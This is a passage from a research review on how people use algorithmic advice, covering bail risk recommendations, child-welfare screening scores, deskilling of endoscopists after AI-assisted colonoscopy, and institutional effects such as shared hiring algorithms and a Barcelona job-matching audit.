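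In Kentucky, a court officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of an arrest and described the case, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level, which was based on a checklist worth up to 24 points and was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

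Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The rate of bail without a money requirement, which she calls lenient bail, rose by about 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones. This was a relative increase of about 50% from the earlier rate of 31%.

She then looked at defendants close to the cut-off, who had similar scores but received different recommendations. After the law, those just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above. But the "high risk" label also began at 14 points, and more of the people above the cut-off had a felony conviction. These differences existed before the law too, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives an estimated effect of 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.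 Only 16% of defendants at this level of risk got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To remove the effect of this requirement, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The label made a difference of 7.9 percentage points there before the law and 9.9 points after it. From the ratio of these two figures, she infers that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. This lowers the bottom of her estimate to 4.6 points, which gives her main finding that the recommendation raised lenient bail for marginal cases by 30% to 40%, from 16% to about 21% or 22%.

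The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%, which comes from less than three months of data before the law. If judges had been using the risk level in only half of cases, the same calculation could not rule out zero effect. Albright's other check is more reassuring. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours with no risk factors, whose low risk judges could easily see without a label. The share given lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. New information about risk does not easily explain that increase.

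Albright cites similar evidence from immigration detention. Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the predictions at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Does a recommendation protect the judge?

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to a judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the legal recommendation, and some of the blame shifts to whoever wrote it.

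Her model assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputation. A judge compares the expected cost of each choice:

- for lenient bail, the chance of misconduct × the blame for it
- for money bail, the chance that the defendant stays in jail × the criticism for detaining him

Suppose a judge counts the expected downside of money bail as 2 units and the blame for a released defendant's crime as 10. She chooses lenient bail if the chance of misconduct is below 20%. If a recommendation reduces the blame to 8, that threshold rises to 25%. Defendants with a risk between 20% and 25% now get lenient bail, even though her opinion of them has not changed.

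Lenient bail rose sharply after the Kentucky law, even though most judges already had the risk levels, so the recommendations seem to have done more than inform judges about risk. This does not prove that judges followed them to avoid blame. The recommendations were part of a state law, and judges may have thought legislators were entitled to decide how much risk to accept. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, so agreeing took slightly less effort. Either explanation could account for the same increase even if judges never worried about their reputations.

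The recommendation's estimated effect was larger for defendants with a risk score of 0 (14.8 points) than for those with a score of 13 (10.1 points). One might expect the opposite from Albright's model, in which protection from blame is worth least when misconduct is unlikely. Her explanation could still hold, because many judges may have been close to choosing lenient bail for the safest defendants, but a general habit of following the default would explain the pattern just as well.

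Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. People called for a Milwaukee prosecutor's removal after a man given low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A better test would check whether recommendations have more influence on judges who will soon face an election, or would vary who issues the recommendation while keeping its content the same. Experiments with mock jurors can test the assumption that following advice reduces blame. Albright has good evidence that recommendations change decisions. Her explanation for this is plausible but not yet proven.

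*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier paper by Albright, which found that the racial gap in detention widened after Kentucky introduced the tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool's recommendations more often, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

### What judges add when they override

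The argument for keeping a human in charge is that a judge may have information the tool lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain.

The researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 75%, the algorithm releases the 75% with the lowest risk scores. Matching the release rates separates skill from strictness, so a judge is not penalised for preferring to release more people. She outperforms the algorithm if fewer of the people she releases miss court or are arrested again.

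The selective labels problem also arises here, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes if released are unobserved. Angelova and colleagues estimated these outcomes by comparing judges who received similar defendants more or less at random. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below a given cut-off, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 14%. A straight line through these points suggests a misconduct rate of 16% if judges released everyone below the cut-off, as the algorithm would. Extending the line from 90% to 100% relies on an assumption, but other ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

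About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 10% of judges beat the algorithm, so the best judges knew something useful.

The better and worse judges used the information in the score in much the same way and overrode it about equally often, but they differed in how they used other information. The worse judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, though that arrest was irrelevant to the defendant in front of them. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources,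 while the worse ones said they gave more to demographic factors such as race.

These findings may not conflict with those from Dane County, where following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge set. The two studies covered different judges and tools, and they made different comparisons. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge set it in about 25%, which put the PSA at a disadvantage on unnecessary bail regardless of how well it ranked defendants. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by matching the algorithm's release rate to each judge's. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges and still make bad recommendations if its threshold for recommending bail is too low.

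The 90% figure from Angelova and colleagues counts judges whose overrides do worse than one particular algorithm, so it should not be read as the share of judges who are incompetent. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that the economist Ashesh Rambachan, using another approach, estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

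The right measure of a decision also depends on what the judge is trying to achieve. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law told bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a worse misconduct rate is a fair sign of a worse decision. Sentencing has more than one purpose. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia courts that used risk scores in felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

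Part of the reason was that Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people seem less to blame. A measure based only on reoffending would count each of these decisions as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may therefore have overestimated judges' prediction errors. Angelova and colleagues found similar results within age groups, so leniency towards the young is less likely to explain their findings. But the measurement problem remains wherever the law allows judges to weigh something other than risk.

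### Child-welfare screeners who saw the wrong score

None of these court studies shows what people do when a tool is plainly malfunctioning. It would be unethical to give child-protection staff false scores as an experiment, but staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received false scores because of a software fault.

Screeners in Allegheny County answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see scores from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts a proxy for maltreatment. If the score for risk of foster placement was 18 or more, screeners saw a "mandatory" label and needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. The county later discovered that the system had been miscalculating some inputs, for example by returning a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated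 the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen.

Screeners paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after they began using it, but the share they investigated of cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. When a case should have had the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever the displayed score, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

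Later events suggest that many of these decisions were sound. Among the families it investigated with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. Selective labels limit this check because the agency learned much less about families it did not investigate.

Screeners were better at catching children whom the tool might have missed than at protecting families whose scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, and 57% of those that should not have had one. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners recognised overestimates.

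The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because it shows what the model would have predicted with better data, which may not be the truth about a family. Some differences between the two scores arose because the records changed as a case developed, for instance when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. A screener might then seem to have detected an error when the later record only reflected what the caller had told her. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the missing data did.

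The study suggests several reasons why screeners caught so many errors. The screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which often contained information the score had missed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do so well, and the study covers only the first 17 months.

### Good predictions in Wisconsin schools

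Even a correct prediction that staff take seriously may not improve outcomes. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) used nearly a decade of data to evaluate the state's early-warning system, the dropout tool that Liu and colleagues cited. The system ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data were also consistent with no benefit.

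That leaves room for a small improvement, which would matter across a whole state. But a teacher who sees that a student is at high risk still needs time to help and something useful to offer, and may already have known he was struggling.

Perdomo and colleagues go further and question whether schools need individual dropout risk scores. Dropping out in Wisconsin depends heavily on which school and district a student attends. They argue that the state could target help just as efficiently using only information about schools and districts, even if individual predictions were highly accurate and effective help existed. They did not test this by running such a programme. If they are right, the money spent on predicting which students will drop out might do more good in schools with high dropout rates.

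### Why the laboratory found more deference

The laboratory and court results look further apart than they are, partly because the studies measure different things. They can be compared by how often advice changed a decision that would otherwise have gone against it. In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the PSA in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and 24.5% after seeing it, a drop of about one disagreement in five. In Kentucky, judges would have required money from about 69% of the defendants covered by the lenient recommendation. The recommendation lowered that share by about 15 percentage points, again changing roughly one in five of the decisions that would have gone against it. In the dermatology study, physicians who used CORA gave up their own answer in 127 of 219 disagreements, or 58%.

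The court figures are net changes, so a judge's shifts towards the advice in some cases and away from it in others would cancel out. They also combine responses to good and bad advice. The difference is still large, and working conditions may partly explain it. A participant reading a written case has little other information to check the machine's answer against, while a judge hears from lawyers and a screener can open the family's file. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, that no simple rule could explain. In the sample they checked by hand, every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that the database did not contain. A tool using the same data would have missed these too.

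The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where an expert could in principle find the right answer. People seem more likely to distrust software that predicts human behaviour, especially after they have seen it fail. Bail judges eventually see failures, because some defendants with favourable scores commit crimes, whereas participants in an hour-long laboratory session may never learn that the advice was wrong.

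Courts also have their own reasons to resist a particular recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where staff sometimes miscalculated the sentence the guidelines recommended. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was mistakenly low and tended to discount one that was mistakenly high. Laboratory studies also found that people follow wrong advice, but the Maryland study shows that the direction of the error matters.

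The field evidence shows that a tool's average effect can be modest when experienced professionals have other information and feel free to disagree, but it does not show that they are immune to bad advice. Nobody planted errors in these courts, and the one study with identifiable errors found that screeners handled some errors much better than others. To learn why, researchers would also need to interview judges and caseworkers, since court records contain decisions but seldom the reasoning behind them.

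### What the field designs miss

Findings from a study of a few judges may not apply to others. Manchanda and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 decisions by 21 Harris County magistrates. A magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If magistrates in a single county differ this much, a recommendation that had little effect on one judge in Wisconsin might have a large effect on another. Studying more cases from the same judge would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't show how other judges respond.

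The bail studies also measure a narrow set of outcomes. They record missed court dates and new offences, which courts already track, but not whether a defendant lost his job while trying to raise bail or whether anyone could explain the decision to him. The Dane County method also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and offends anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller definition of a correct decision would consider what happens under both choices, which would require stronger assumptions.

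The tools are also simple by current standards. Kentucky's was a checklist that a court officer could complete by hand, and the PSA uses only a few facts, most of which a judge can see for herself. The Dane County analysis included Llama 3 only as a hypothetical replacement for the judge. The judge never read its advice, so the trial provides no evidence of how judges would respond to a language model's recommendation.

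## What months of AI use do to professional skill

Deskilling develops with regular use, so a test of one session cannot detect it. A doctor who follows wrong advice in a 75-minute experiment may be just as skilled afterwards. A study that always leaves the tool on can't detect deskilling either, because the tool may make up for the skill its users have lost.

Researchers need to measure people's unaided performance before and after months of using an AI tool, and compare the change with that of a group that never had the tool. Suppose the share of patients in whom doctors detect a disease without the tool falls from 30% to 26% over a year. If it also falls from 30% to 27% among colleagues who never had the tool, perhaps because patients are healthier, the tool explains only one of the four percentage points.

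Most of the clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

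### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After its introduction, the software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine without it.

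Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted in Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

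### What else changed in those months

The study had no comparison group of doctors without AI, and the centres began assigning days at random only after they introduced AI. The comparison between the two periods is therefore observational. *Brainrot* (2026) treats the result as showing that exposure to AI substantially reduced doctors' ability, but this design cannot establish that.

The centres also became busier for a reason unrelated to AI. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the inspections took.

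The patients differed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences like these, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained.

The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell by 15.1 points, while the 14 men's fell by 2.9, a drop that could be due to chance. The rate at the centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points. Its first three months may have been unusually good, in which case some decline was likely anyway. Such luck could explain why rates fell further at some centres than others, but not why they fell at all four.

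*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the further objection that two other measures did not fall significantly. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy is weak evidence against deskilling, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That is about a fifth, as with the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, is a better reason for doubt because it stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the confidence interval includes changes of almost half in either direction.

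Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than skill. A doctor who used the software one day might look less carefully without it the next, but recover within weeks of giving it up. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

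### Studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists for three years at one Japanese centre. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection with CUSUM, a running total of results against a target. With a target of 25%, for example, a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma might add 0.75 to the total, and one that finds nothing might subtract 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients would finish at +5.

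Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before using the AI maintained a higher rate when working without it, and the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers, who included a co-author of the Polish study, measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced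 doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's rate without AI differed significantly between the first and last periods.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres | One centre | Three clinics |
| Unaided colonoscopies | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| Study period | Six months | Three years | About three and a half years |
| Unaided work after AI arrived | Alongside work with AI | Alongside work with AI | After removal of AI |
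| Doctors who never had AI | None | None | None |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6.0 points | No decline | No significant change |

The longer studies allowed more time for a gradual loss of skill to appear, but also more time for the doctors to improve for other reasons. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors performed their final unaided colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first ones. They might have improved more if they had never used AI, but there was no comparison group to test this.

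The Norwegian result also does not rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not improved their detection either, so they may not have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. Testing this would require following the same doctors while they use the AI and after it is removed.

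Trainees may respond differently because they are still acquiring the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each of six newly trained doctors performed. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. This is evidence against the fear that AI prevents trainees from learning to find adenomas themselves, but with only three doctors in each group, differences in talent or teaching could explain the gap.

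### When the gain outweighs the loss

Deskilling matters less if the aid is almost always on. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the US Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices to a random selection of its facilities. The study covered over 334,000 colonoscopies, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without, a gain of 4.9 percentage points relative to the facilities without them. The study did not separately test how doctors performed once the device was off.

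A hospital can estimate whether such a gain makes up for a loss of unaided skill. Let *g* be the rise in the detection rate when the AI is on and *l* the fall when it is off, both compared with doctors who have never used it. If the AI is off in a share *s* of cases, the average change is

(1 − *s*)*g* − *sl*

The gain and the loss cancel when *s* = *g* / (*g* + *l*).

Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 percentage points. If months of AI use lower doctors' detection rate without AI by 6 points, as in Poland, the gain and loss cancel out when the AI is off for 57% of patients (8/(8 + 6)). The ends of the Polish confidence interval give 83% and 43%. With a 6-point loss, a hospital that had the AI on for 98% of patients would gain about 7.7 points overall.

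The 8-point gain may be an overestimate. Budzyń and colleagues note that the doctors in those trials may already have lost some skill through using AI, which would lower their unaided results and inflate the AI's apparent benefit. If their unaided rate had already fallen by 6 points, the true gain would be 2 points, and the break-even share would drop to 25%. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. A three-month trial at her own hospital found no significant benefit from the device, and if there is no gain, any loss of skill would make the AI harmful on balance.

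At the Polish centres, the detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before its introduction, so on those figures even using the AI in every procedure would not have improved on the earlier rate. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Heavier workloads or healthier patients could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

The formula treats every adenoma as equally important. In trials that reported advanced growths, AI raised their detection rate only from 11.5% to 12.7%. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors in the Japanese study found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the cancers were large, so an unmeasured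 difference between the patients is a likelier explanation. Nobody has yet shown that the extra detections prevent cancer.

Both *g* and *l* may also change over time. A doctor who has lost skill will miss more of the growths that the AI fails to mark, which reduces the gain from having it on. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. But if the gain is 8 points and the loss is 6, detection is 14 points lower with the AI off than with it on, so turning it off for 5% of patients would lower the overall rate by 0.7 points. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this drop, provided it maintains skill equally well.

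### Trials that follow people over time

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. It defines four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose doctors would have the following detection rates after a year.

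| | AI off now | AI on now |
|---|---|---|
| Never used AI before | 30% | 38% |
| Used AI all year | 26% | 35% |

- The immediate effect is what AI does the first time a doctor uses it (38 − 30 = +8 points).
- The habituation effect is how a year of use changes performance with the AI on (35 − 38 = −3).
- The global effect compares always having AI with never having it (35 − 30 = +5).
- The skilling effect is how a year of use changes performance once the AI is off (26 − 30 = −4).

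A one-session trial would measure only the 8-point benefit. In the break-even formula, the gain should be the global effect and the loss should be the skilling effect with its sign reversed. The break-even share is therefore 56% (5/9), not the 67% implied by the immediate effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four. Some doctors always have the AI, some never do, some start without it and receive it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times. In the sixth month, researchers can estimate the skilling effect by comparing doctors who have just lost the AI with doctors who have not yet had it. They can estimate the immediate effect by comparing doctors who have just received it with that same group who have not yet had it.

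With 12 monthly steps, such a trial would need 24 doctors just to put one in each arm, more than the Polish study had in total, and far more for useful precision. Giving half the doctors AI throughout and the other half none measures the global effect more efficiently, but it can't isolate the other three effects. Many trials instead randomise each case, as the Dane County bail trial did, so earlier use of the tool may also affect the unaided cases.

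The proposed design also assumes that doctors do not influence one another and that the algorithm stays the same, but doctors talk to their colleagues and vendors update their software. Its skilling effect measures performance just after the AI is removed, so researchers would need to keep testing those doctors to tell a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

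Most of the recent research outside endoscopy concerns people learning a task, not professionals losing an established skill. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to generative AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that AI improved performance while people had it but gave no reliable advantage afterwards. Even so, people who had used AI rated their success in the unaided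 round higher than people who had not used it did. This suggests that professionals may not notice when their skills are declining.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises two longer studies. A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores but lowered their closed-book exam scores. Rani and colleagues tested participants on new items just after they had used AI and found that their accuracy declined over four weeks, but the study had no comparison group without AI.

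How an assistant helps seems to matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered high-school students' later unaided scores, while a tutor that guided them in steps largely avoided the harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), one group's assistant gave them feedback meant to make them reflect on how they were using it. They later performed close to a group that had never had AI. The feedback may have helped preserve their learning, but they did not outperform people who had worked alone.

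## Audits, fieldwork and surveys inside institutions

Researchers can switch off the AI to test whether a doctor has lost skill, but they have no such test for an institution, where AI changes who decides, what staff write down and what managers count as good work. In the benefits agency, the caseworker used to choose which claims to question. Now the vendor's model and the agency's threshold determine this before she opens a file. She used to write a paragraph explaining why she had stopped a payment, and now she selects "system flag" from a menu. If thirty other agencies buy the same tool, a family that it scores wrongly in one city will look suspicious in the next one too. If managers report only how many frauds the agency catches, getting money to people entitled to it may become a smaller part of the job.

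Researchers look for such effects by auditing an organisation's records, interviewing its staff and surveying the people it makes decisions about.

### Discretion moves to the people who design the system

The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that social policy takes shape at "street level", where front-line officials use their discretion, the freedom to judge individual cases, to decide who gets their attention and leniency. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that information technology was ending this arrangement in some large public agencies. They wrote that street-level officials had vanished in some fields, and that system analysts and software designers are the key actors in what they call a system-level bureaucracy.

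Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment. A caseworker who learns that a claimant was in hospital can make an exception. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) says that once the rule is in software, the agency can soften it only by redesigning the system, for instance by adding a field for hospital stays. The paper adds that requiring human oversight does not remove this difference. That seems too strong where a caseworker has the time and authority to override the software, though each override helps only one claimant.

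Moving discretion away from front-line officials is not always harmful. Kentucky's judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A software rule treats identical records identically, and legislators can debate it if the vendor discloses it. AI-assisted decision-making is also not a full system-level bureaucracy, because an official still makes the final decision. How much discretion the official keeps depends on whether they can see the cases the software filtered out and how hard it is to disagree with the software.

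An agency's purpose may also shift towards whatever it can count. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance* points out that the effects of support, such as a crisis that never happened, are much harder to present than the effects of control. A benefits agency can report how many payments it stopped, but it cannot easily count the families who avoided eviction because their payments arrived on time. This argument is plausible, and it would also apply to an agency that used paper files, but a fraud score could strengthen the effect by giving managers a new number to watch.

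### People whom every employer rejects

An algorithm can reject a job applicant for an arbitrary reason, such as a quirk in the training data that has nothing to do with the job. Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that such arbitrariness is a moral concern only in special circumstances. One is when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, so that a person loses one opportunity after another for the same arbitrary reason. Group-fairness metrics may not reveal this, because a model can select equal shares of every group while misjudging the same individuals each time.

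Suppose 1,000 people apply to ten employers, each of which rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, about one person will be rejected by all ten (0.5¹⁰ × 1,000). If they share one model and one cut-off, all ten will reject the same 500. An auditor who visited any single employer would find a 50% rejection rate in both cases.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that 42 of the models supplied by the company pymetrics each screened applicants for more than one employer, so a rejection at one employer meant rejection at any other that used the same model. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten.

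Ten employers that each independently rejected 72% of applicants would also shut out about 4% of them, so that figure needs a comparison. The paper compares it with the largest earlier study of hiring decisions, which sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. In that study, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because real applicants differ in how well they suit the work, and some would be rejected everywhere for that reason. But in a simulation, every pymetrics applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one of the company's models, so those rejected everywhere they applied might have done better by applying elsewhere.

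Failing every employer's screen and ending up without work are slightly different harms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the objection to shared hiring algorithms by asking which candidates finally get jobs. Ten employers with ten vacancies will probably fill them all whether or not they share a model, so sharing may change who misses out more than how many do. That is little comfort to the people affected. The paper describes a man who discovered that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

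### Seven stages of a job search in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, an outside vendor's platform, and send each employer a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. She works for Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, and used the firm's own method.

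She divided the process into seven stages and asked what the agency could see at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description | A procedure for reviewing its requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst turns the description into filters and keywords | A record of the keywords |
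| 4. Search | The analyst searches TalentClue | The matching and ranking logic, and a record of which filters analysts used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns matching profiles | A record of the candidates it left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst chooses among the profiles | Reasons for including or excluding anyone |
| 7. Hiring | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the outcome |

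A test of the platform alone would begin at stage 4 and would not examine the analyst's search. Suppose 200 men and 200 women could do a warehouse job, and the analyst searches for "forklift", which appears in the profiles of 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The platform correctly returns those 180 profiles, but a qualified woman is half as likely as a qualified man to appear. At Barcelona Activa, nobody would have saved the keyword or the names of the 220 people it excluded, so an auditor could not have discovered the disparity later.

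TalentClue's filters include sex and age, and the agency kept no record of whether analysts used them. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or share the results of any fairness tests it had run. Outsiders cannot tell whether the platform looks for exact words or similar meanings. The agency was therefore responsible for shortlists it could not fully explain.

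Overall, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures imply that women were hired at about 93% of the men's rate, well above the 80% that American guidelines use as a benchmark for adverse impact. But in jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 79%. The ratio was 76% for full-time jobs, while women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs. The hiring figure is the least reliable of these because the agency did not systematically collect data on employers' decisions.

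These gaps are group-fairness metrics, and an evaluator could have found them by splitting the shortlisting data by salary and working hours. Galdón-Clavell nevertheless presents them as proof of what an audit of a model's output would miss. No metric could explain the gaps, however. They might come from who registered, the platform's filtering or the analysts' choices, and she acknowledges that she can't separate the three with her data. The data include nothing about candidates' qualifications, skills or experience, and 24% of the records don't give a gender.

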